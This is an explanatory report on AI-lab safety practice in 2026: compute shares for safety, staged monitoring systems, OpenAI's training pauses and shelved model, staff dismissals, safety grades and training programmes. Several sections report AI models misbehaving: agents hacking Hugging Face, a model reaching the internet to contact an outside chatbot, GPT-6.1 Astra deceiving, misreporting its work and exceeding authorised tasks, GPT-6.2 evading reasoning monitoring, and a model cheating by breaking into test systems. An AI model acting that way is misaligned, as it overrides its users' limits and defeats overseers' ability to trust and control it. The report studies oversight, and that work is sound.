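In September 2026 Anthropic published some of its own figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how the companies divide their compute.

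Anthropic gave its own figures for both people and computing power. The compute figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, used 6% of the compute for AI research and development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety's share was 12% in research led by AI agents, so it must have been below 6% in the rest of Anthropic's research.

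Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the same 6 to 12% goes to "safety monitoring". That seems mistaken, because the examples in Infobae are kinds of research, and monitoring is a separate cost.

The 6% may be too low. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. A looser rule would have given safety a larger share. The figure also covers a single week, which could be unusual in either direction. A large training run that week, for example, would have lowered safety's share. Anthropic says it will publish the measurements regularly, and it wants its embedded evaluators to monitor them, which should make the figure more reliable.

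The 6% is a share of research compute only. Anthropic also uses a lot of compute for inference, or running finished models, mostly for customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. If safety's share of research compute had also been 6% that year, Anthropic would have spent about $246 million on compute for safety research, equal to 3.6% of its compute spending and 2.5% of its total expenses.

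A small share of a frontier company's compute is still worth a lot of money compared with what other safety researchers have. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You. If research took the same share of this as it did of compute spending in 2025, and safety got 6% of the research compute, safety research used roughly $350 million of compute that quarter. That is more than twice what Coefficient Giving granted for technical safety research in all of 2025.

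Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so safety keeps a constant share only if its compute also quadruples every year. Capability research would then be growing just as fast, from a much larger base.

### Why monitoring is a separate cost

After its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its most capable models during training and testing. In August it estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though the amount varies widely between types of work. This figure is unrelated to the 20% from 2023.

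The monitoring works in stages. Detectors that need little computing power check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to AI agents to investigate, and more powerful agents take over if necessary. In serious cases, the system alerts staff in the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

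OpenAI's monitoring system adds 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this does not mean OpenAI devotes 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. The system at first covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. OpenAI later added all tool use by its unreleased Astra model. If the monitored inference made up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring it would add only 2% to the company's total.

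Monitoring is an operating cost, like paying for security guards. It may prevent serious harm, and OpenAI won't bill customers for the overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. But the cost rises with the number of agents the company runs, even if nobody learns anything new about how to make them safe. A company that doubled its use of agents could double its monitoring bill while cutting its safety research, and the cut might not show if the company reported one total for "safety".

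Anthropic runs a similar system. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and the system screened each action before an agent carried it out. Going by Soni's figures, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. Anthropic hasn't given a cost for the system, so its spending on monitoring can't yet be compared with OpenAI's.

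### Do publications show a company's priorities?

Publications are easier to count than employees or chips. In January 2026, Finke collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026). Finke used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title how likely the publication was to be about safety, then estimated how safety's share of each company's publications had changed over time.

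Contrary to the companies' reputations, safety's share was rising at OpenAI and, more slowly, at Google DeepMind, but had fallen steadily at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its publications around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

This conclusion is too strong. As a reader pointed out, the study didn't cover Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company puts many of its safety posts. Finke agreed that a second version should include it. The three collections also have different standards for inclusion, since a paper in DeepMind's index doesn't have to be as important as a post on OpenAI's blog. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers safety's share.

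A more basic problem is that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Finke had expected successful results to come out after about six months, but a reader replied that frontier companies hardly ever share them. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes eight of each. Safety would make up half its publications but only a tenth of its projects. If the company then published only two of the capability projects, safety's share of its publications would rise to 80%, even though its research hadn't changed.

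OpenAI's improvement could therefore reflect more safety research, more secrecy about capabilities, or both. Finke similarly suggests that Anthropic's decline came from the people who build its products starting to publish more. A publication count can show which companies share useful safety research with outsiders, but it is very weak evidence of how they divide their resources.

### Should companies have to spend a fixed share on safety?

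In May 2024, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in the journal *Science* for big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that share, although the call covers whole research budgets and a wider range of work.

OpenAI's superalignment team shows why a minimum share of compute for safety might help. Every quarter the team had to compete for chips with teams whose work would bring in revenue sooner, and by most accounts it competed less successfully after losing its most influential member. A fixed share of the company's current compute would have protected it from both problems and grown with the company, unlike a fixed percentage of the compute OpenAI had in 2023.

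One argument against a quota is that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic said when it published its figures. A third of Anthropic's research compute in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost about $2 billion, on the same assumptions as before. That is slightly more than all the philanthropists in Manifund's table expected to give to AI safety all year. Even 500 safety researchers would have had $4 million each to spend on compute in three months, and some of it would probably have gone to experiments that weren't worth running. But this argument is getting weaker, because AI agents now do some of the research and can use a lot of compute without a company hiring anyone.

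A quota would also encourage companies to relabel their work. Suppose 6% of a company's research compute goes purely to safety, and another 30% goes to training methods that make its models both safer and more useful. If those methods improve safety and usefulness equally, the company reports 6% under Anthropic's rule. If it counts them as safety work, it reports 36% and meets the one-third target without changing its research. A regulator would need a precise definition of safety research and enough access to check how the company applied it.

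Meeting the quota wouldn't guarantee good research, either. One of Finke's readers thought that none of the companies' safety work could prevent AI from killing everyone, so it didn't matter how much of it they did. Few safety researchers would go that far, but a company could fill a quota with easy projects. It could also double its capability research as long as it doubled its safety research, which might make the world more dangerous if the capability work produced results faster.

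IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed identifying the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Policymakers would give a company incentives to move resources out of one of these kinds of research only if it had crossed the threshold. The company could use those resources to make automated research safer or society more resilient. It could also use them to run existing models for more customers and build new applications, so it could comply without doing any more safety research.

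## Can safety staff change what an AI company does?

Safety staff can change a company's plans, but mostly when its executives are willing to act on what the staff find. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training after its models reached the internet when they weren't supposed to, and it shelved a model that did badly in safety tests shortly before its planned release. That year it also reorganised its safety teams, lost its head of safety and dismissed three safety researchers. The researchers say they lost their jobs for speaking out or working closely with outsiders, which OpenAI denies.

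### How a safety finding can delay a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally customers get it. The model has to pass a safety review each time before it moves to the next stage.

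While developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can start using it. If a model passes, reviewers still have to judge whether the protections around it are, together, good enough for what it can do and access. A bad finding, such as that a model sometimes hides its mistakes, doesn't automatically stop the model, because reviewers might accept an occasional fault if they think monitoring would catch it in time.

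The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, may then review the decision, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. OpenAI uses "may" for both, so it is unclear which decisions require review or oversight.

OpenAI's leaders can overrule the advisory group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, recommends that the leaders give up this power. The board committee is a stronger check, at least on paper, because OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general lets the committee order the company to hold back a model.

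OpenAI also wants the people who propose a training run to argue that it is safe, so that safety staff don't have to argue that it is dangerous. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI, but even a rough version would help safety staff by shifting the burden of proof.

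A newer system, Control Room, enforces some of these decisions automatically. Every research task has its own identifier, and a model can't produce an answer until the system approves the task. Once someone decides to stop a task, the model halts within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. If Control Room fails, it blocks every model it covers until engineers restore the system.

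The index's reviewers judged Anthropic's safety framework to be comparatively detailed, and gave the company a B for governance and accountability, against a C for OpenAI. Anthropic has also promised outside audits of how it follows the framework. METR's researchers work inside Anthropic and can publish what they find without its permission, which gives safety staff there another way to get a concern noticed.

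The index gave Google DeepMind a C-. The company has Shane Legg's council on extreme risks, but the index found it unclear which internal body, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and settle who has the authority to decide.

### Why did OpenAI stop?

The best evidence that safety findings can affect a company's plans comes from OpenAI between July and November 2026.

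| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face, and OpenAI stops some research work that lets models run code or use the internet |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that its coming Astra model may have "critical" hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
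| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra "critical" and says its safeguards are good enough for release |
| September | A research model gets limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI pauses its most advanced training again |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Training resumes, with the models cut off from the internet |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

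The August pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models OpenAI meant to release. Engineers used the time to harden the research environments and extend monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. In a small example of safety work getting priority for a scarce resource, the company moved safety and alignment work into the secured environments first, so some other researchers had to wait longer.

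Mia Glaese, who oversees both research and safety at OpenAI, told reporters that the company was committed to higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development" (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*).

However, this took a public disaster. After the hack, OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had carried on as before. The company also kept smaller experiments going, and it restarted the large run only ten days after announcing that it was on hold.

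OpenAI's decision on Astra was less clear-cut. Astra was the first OpenAI model rated "critical", which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, then decided that new safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. At first, OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work.

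OpenAI had some evidence for this judgement. It had built a test based on the Hugging Face hack, in which a model faces very hard tasks and can cheat by breaking into the systems around it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards. Astra never tried. But Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this version of Astra was already very good at recognising tests. A model that can tell it is in a test might behave better there than elsewhere, so Astra's result may be weaker evidence than it looks.

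The second pause began after a research model used internet address lookups to contact an outside chatbot during training. OpenAI says the monitor it had installed after the first incident caught this. Without that earlier work by the safety staff, the company might have missed the problem it stopped to fix.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is even better evidence, because nothing had yet gone wrong in public. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Its safety staff found that the model was more deceptive than the previous version, didn't always report accurately what it had done and, without checking first, went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

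The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a big developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to cancel a product.

OpenAI probably gave up less with this decision than it seems. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it had a replacement ready by November. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so safety and commercial interests largely aligned. A harder test of the safety staff's influence would be a model that customers loved and only the safety team worried about.

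The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, wasn't clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling. It performed about as well on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Jain had rejected GPT-6.1 for two faults, one of which was poor reporting. OpenAI may have found this fault much milder in the new model, but its safety standard evidently permits some poor reporting.

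California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, calling the Hugging Face hack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also alleged, ITPro reports, that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A count of 80 incidents suggests that the pauses came late, but it doesn't show that they were insincere.

Anthropic has given one comparable example. It says it delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work, but it hasn't said how long the delay lasted or whether its safety staff asked for it.

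### Does merging safety teams into research weaken them?

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since it disbanded the superalignment team in 2024. In February 2026 it ended its Mission Alignment team, a small group that promoted the company's stated mission to its staff and the public. Of the year's changes, this one mattered least for safety research, because the team's job was to explain the mission rather than test models.

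OpenAI's July reorganisation mattered more. It put the safety teams under Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Jain replaced Johannes Heidecke, at first temporarily, when he left as head of safety systems. Heidecke had held that job since 2024, and his responsibilities had included alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

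Then in August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the two sides largely agree on what changed. Senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects, such as biological risk and hacking, and nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI says the team still exists because the leaders of this work all report to Jain. Constantin argues that no single team now has an overview of all the risks.

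Whether anyone still has time to think about how the risks combine matters more than what a company calls its teams. A model that is good at both hacking and AI research could be more dangerous than a specialist in either area would conclude alone. At OpenAI, considering the risks together now seems to be the job of Jain, who also approves releases and runs several other teams.

There is a good case for merging safety with research. A separate safety team often sees a model only when it is nearly finished, and can then do little except object. Safety staff within the research organisation can change how the company trains the model. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to work at many stages, from the earliest training to more careful grading of its answers during reinforcement learning. A separate team would have struggled to do much of that work. The superalignment team was separate,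 and it still didn't get the chips it asked for.

The case against merging safety and research under one leader is that this person can settle serious disputes between them privately, and also has research deadlines to meet. With separate leaders, such a dispute goes to the chief executive, and other people hear about it.

The pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 all came after the July merger, so the merger didn't leave the safety staff powerless. Glaese might have found it easier to pause training because she didn't need another vice-president's consent. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny throughout those months, and the merged structure has not yet been tested in a quiet year, when nobody outside would notice if the company ignored a warning.

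### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. The three went public on 8 October. The table gives their accounts of what OpenAI told them, drawn from KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and The Indian Express (2026).

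| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had needed access for earlier work and couldn't get the IT staff to remove it |

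Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the hack. He says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

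OpenAI says that a thorough investigation found the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the recommendations the three made, which included continuing to work with outside researchers and preserving people's ability to monitor models.

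Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has kept its evidence private. It may have good reasons, since employers rarely discuss dismissals, but the public has only a general accusation and three specific denials to go on. The three cases may also differ. Many companies would dismiss someone for reading an executive's email without permission, if that is what happened, whatever the person's views on safety.

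Later events support each side a little. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but six weeks later OpenAI gave METR access to its largest training run. However, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo restricts what the assessors can publish from conversations with employees, which may mean OpenAI is still wary of what its researchers tell outsiders.

The dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to outside evaluators, even if OpenAI was entirely justified. A researcher who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and the safest response is to say less. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell METR and the other assessors, without discussing the three cases.

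### What can staff do when they disagree?

Employees who lose an argument inside a company can resign, organise with colleagues, talk to the press or report the company to the authorities.

Resignations can attract attention, as Jan Leike's did in 2024. In 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, partly because of the Hugging Face hack at its rival, and gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. According to KJZZ, lawmakers and others outside the field took notice. But people who resign give up their say in the next decision, and the colleagues who stay may be less worried. Not every departure is a protest, and Stan's report of Heidecke's exit doesn't attribute it to a disagreement over safety.

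Staff have had more visible success by acting together. In July over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for "pacing", a term Wang had coined for slowing the most advanced development so that safety work can catch up. By September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for a slower pace, though that is much easier than adopting one. The hack probably did more than the letter to change their minds.

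Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside and around the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that by November many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could ever be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety, or said that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

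Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face hack involved unreleased models, so a company that cancels a launch but keeps using the model for its own research removes only part of the danger. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The Axios report is good evidence that some people who know the models have serious doubts, but poor evidence of how many share them. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* also points out that Axios did not name the staff. After the report came out, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear from these employees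 directly.

Safety staff would need legal protection to speak openly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier companies from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. It also requires the largest companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules would help an employee with clear evidence of a specific danger, but they would do less for one who spoke to a journalist or got into trouble for being too open with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, since neither is a government authority.

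Companies' whistleblowing policies vary widely. The Future of Life Institute assesses whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and whether staff seem to feel safe using it. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise a former employer. At Z.ai, a Chinese company, they found no clear way for staff to report concerns.

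### Promises to pause

Safety staff have a stronger position if the company has already promised to stop under certain conditions. They then only need to show that those conditions have been met, without having to argue that stopping is good for business.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. In some cases the pledge now depends on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires at each level of capability. One reviewer accused the companies of moving the goalposts. Another, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, said they were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

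The companies have a serious argument for the change. If a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world could end up no safer. But a pledge that depends on competitors is much harder for safety staff to invoke, because they have to show both that their own company's model is dangerous and that rivals will hold back, and they are in no position to know what rivals will do.

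The same problem affects the companies' calls for a joint slowdown. According to the Future of Life Institute in July, the slowdown would take effect only if several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, all stopped together on terms that each could verify. Nobody had defined what would start such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. OpenAI's pause a few weeks later was more useful than these calls because it didn't depend on other companies.

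Weakened promises could also have legal effects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly use such policies to hold companies to account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its practices under legislation such as the EU's AI Act, while its older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and can go beyond what the law requires. A company can more easily withdraw its strictest commitments if they are in a voluntary document.

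### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute tries to compare all this across the industry in its index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D+ for "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
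|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The experts graded against fixed standards, so Anthropic's C+ means they found even the best company mediocre. Even companies that publish a lot of safety research got low grades for existential safety. The experts thought much of this research would help people notice a dangerous model but not prevent the danger.

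Small differences in grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. The experts also decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and not all of them graded every area. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is far too large for differences in grading to explain.

A bigger limitation is that the experts relied mostly on public documents and a voluntary survey, and couldn't verify the companies' claims. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but a company can also raise its grade by disclosing more without becoming any safer. The institute acknowledges that its approach may undervalue hard-to-document things like safety culture.

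The grades are also based only on evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they don't reflect the Hugging Face hack, the two pauses, the shelved model or the dismissals. OpenAI, which got a C, has changed a lot since that date.

The institute also campaigns on the issues it grades, and says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that sincerely disagrees with the statement could lose marks for its opinion. The effect must be small, though, because this is one of ten indicators in one of six areas. Leaving out the whole area would give Anthropic an average of about 2.4, which is still a C+.

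Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, was also an early investor in Anthropic, the top-ranked company. The institute says it chose panel members without conflicts of interest, and the panel, not Tallinn, set the grades. The panel also criticised Anthropic over its military work and its weaker promise to pause.

The governance column is the most relevant to whether safety staff have influence, but it measures structures and policies. No column shows how often a company's executives followed the advice they received.

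### The White House Accord

Six companies have promised the US government to give safety staff a formal role. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. xAI is part of SpaceX, and later announcements list SpaceX instead. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the ceremony but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

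The signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

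| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to check that its models are safe |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring basic internal standards for those controls into force |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee that reviews compliance |

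The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors have no deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor and no agreed method of testing, so each company can choose an auditor and a method that suit it. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually become law.

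OpenAI already had most of what the accord requires, including safety teams and a board committee, and it has since brought in its four embedded assessors. The accord should make more difference at xAI, where the index's reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

The most useful part of the accord for safety staff is the board committee, because it is supposed to receive reports from the internal team as well as the outside auditor. An employee who thinks a launch is dangerous could then reach people who don't run the launch. How well this works will depend on whether executives can edit the team's reports to the committee, which the accord's published terms don't settle. The committee's deadline is also the least firm of the five. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes White House wording that the companies "will aim"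 to have it meet by 31 January.

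## How do people enter the field, and where do they end up?

A common route into AI safety research starts with a free online course, followed by technical training, a part-time project under a mentor and a full-time fellowship, though few people take every step. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, offered places to 5.7% of its applicants in summer 2026, and about 80% of its past fellows work on AI safety or security. It's unclear how many of them would have entered the field without MATS, because it picks people who already have good prospects.

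### The usual route

| Programme | Length | Who can get in | Share accepted | What participants get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, introductory course | 25 to 40 hours, online | Anyone, for the first course | Not published | Free teaching |
| ARENA, technical training | 5 weeks, full-time in London | Good programmers who pass a coding test and an interview | About 6% | Teaching, travel and housing |
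| SPAR, mentored project | 3 months, 5 to 20 hours a week, remote | People with or without research experience | About 8% | Mentoring, but no pay as of early 2025 |
| MATS, research fellowship | 12 weeks, full-time, mainly in Berkeley or London | People who can show research potential | 5.7% | $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and compute |

BlueDot Impact teaches students in groups of about eight, who do two or three hours of reading before each two-hour discussion. They can finish a course in five days or take five weeks. BlueDot recommends starting with its course on the strategy of artificial general intelligence, which has no entry requirements. Its technical course expects a basic understanding of how developers train language models. BlueDot has raised $71 million and has more than 10,000 alumni, or about $7,000 for each. Teaching a student must cost much less, because the money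 also pays for grants, in-person programmes and future work.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches people to build and study AI models. Participants write a small language model from scratch, examine its inner workings, train agents that learn by trial and error, and design tests of what models can do. They spend the last week on their own project. For its course in May and June 2026, ARENA received 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous one. It chose 35 people, eight of whom couldn't come, and 26 finished. (Its summary lists 30 offers, but 35 fits the number who started.) On average, participants thought they would have needed almost ten weeks to learn the material on their own. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all.

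Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 to the programme of that name, known as ARENA. If the grant paid for two courses with 55 participants in total, as the latest two had, each place cost about £15,000. A reader of an earlier ARENA report objected that five weeks with all expenses paid was not a cheap way to find out that AI safety isn't for you, and that a hackathon would cost less. ARENA replied that each extra participant adds only travel and accommodation costs, and that it selects people who are likely to be able to contribute.

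The nonprofit Kairos runs SPAR, which pairs newcomers with researchers who need help on a project. SPAR doesn't require research experience, and it offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. For its latest round, it received 6,000 applications and expected to accept well over 500 people (Kairos, 2026). An applicant's chances depend heavily on the project. In autumn 2025, the most popular project attracted 249 applications and the least popular five, so SPAR advises people to apply for several.

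MATS is much more expensive to run. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS (2026) offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for compute on top of their stipend. Over three months, the stipend and compute could come to about $67,000 per fellow, before housing, meals, travel and staff. MATS mentors work at frontier companies and independent organisations. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, with its researchers as mentors, which lets the company see how people work before deciding whether to hire them.

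Most MATS fellows don't come through the earlier programmes in the table. Of 218 current and former fellows, only 13 had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, and 7 between ARENA and MATS.

### How MATS chooses

MATS's summer 2026 round began with 2,203 applicants. An AI model screened out about a tenth of them, and AI-graded scores for research, technical and other skills helped cut the rest to 804. They applied to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

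The selection process isn't very good at predicting who will do well. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of its fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped determine who got in but were almost unrelated to those ratings.

The coding test may be more useful than this suggests. MATS could only compare people it had admitted. Most of them had presumably scored well, and small differences between good scores may mean little. Dropping the test could let in people who can't program well enough. But the weak predictions suggest that some rejected applicants would have done as well as some who got in.

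### Other ways in

A PhD usually takes four to six years, far longer than any fellowship. It gives people time to become experts in a hard problem and prepares them to supervise others. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Twelve of the 26 people who finished ARENA's 2026 course had a doctorate or were working towards one, some in fields as distant as epidemiology and particle physics.

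Some funders have become less willing to pay for doctorates. BlueDot generally won't fund a master's or a PhD because it thinks most people have a more direct route into the work. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship and isn't taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme, according to Manifund. A student who starts now may not finish until after 2030, which is a serious drawback if very powerful AI arrives sooner. But if the field stops training PhD students, it will have fewer people to mentor newcomers later.

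Data on applicants' qualifications don't yet show whether people are avoiding doctorates. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with doctoral-level education fell from 28% to 8% between two consecutive cohorts. But the categories for the later cohort add up to only 75%, so missing answers or a change in the form may explain most of the fall.

Software engineers can often move into safety research without another degree. MATS began as a side project by students linked to a Stanford initiative, who wanted to prepare engineers for safety careers. Coefficient Giving granted the project $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. ARENA used to attract many mid-career engineers, but only one person on its 2026 course was working as a software engineer when the course began.

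Engineers who can't afford to leave their jobs can apply for one of BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, which range from $20,000 to $200,000. BlueDot has made 84 grants totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. Applicants must already have done something relevant, such as research or policy work. Recipients must work on the transition full-time, send weekly progress updates, and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. BlueDot can't send money to some countries, including India and China, so many of the world's engineers can't get a grant.

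BlueDot became more important to career changers in September 2026, when it took over Coefficient Giving's career grant programme, along with money to support it. The two had been assessing applications together since May, with Coefficient Giving making the final decisions. Halcyon Futures, a funder that helps start new organisations, offers career grants of up to $500,000 and says it has supported 200 transitions.

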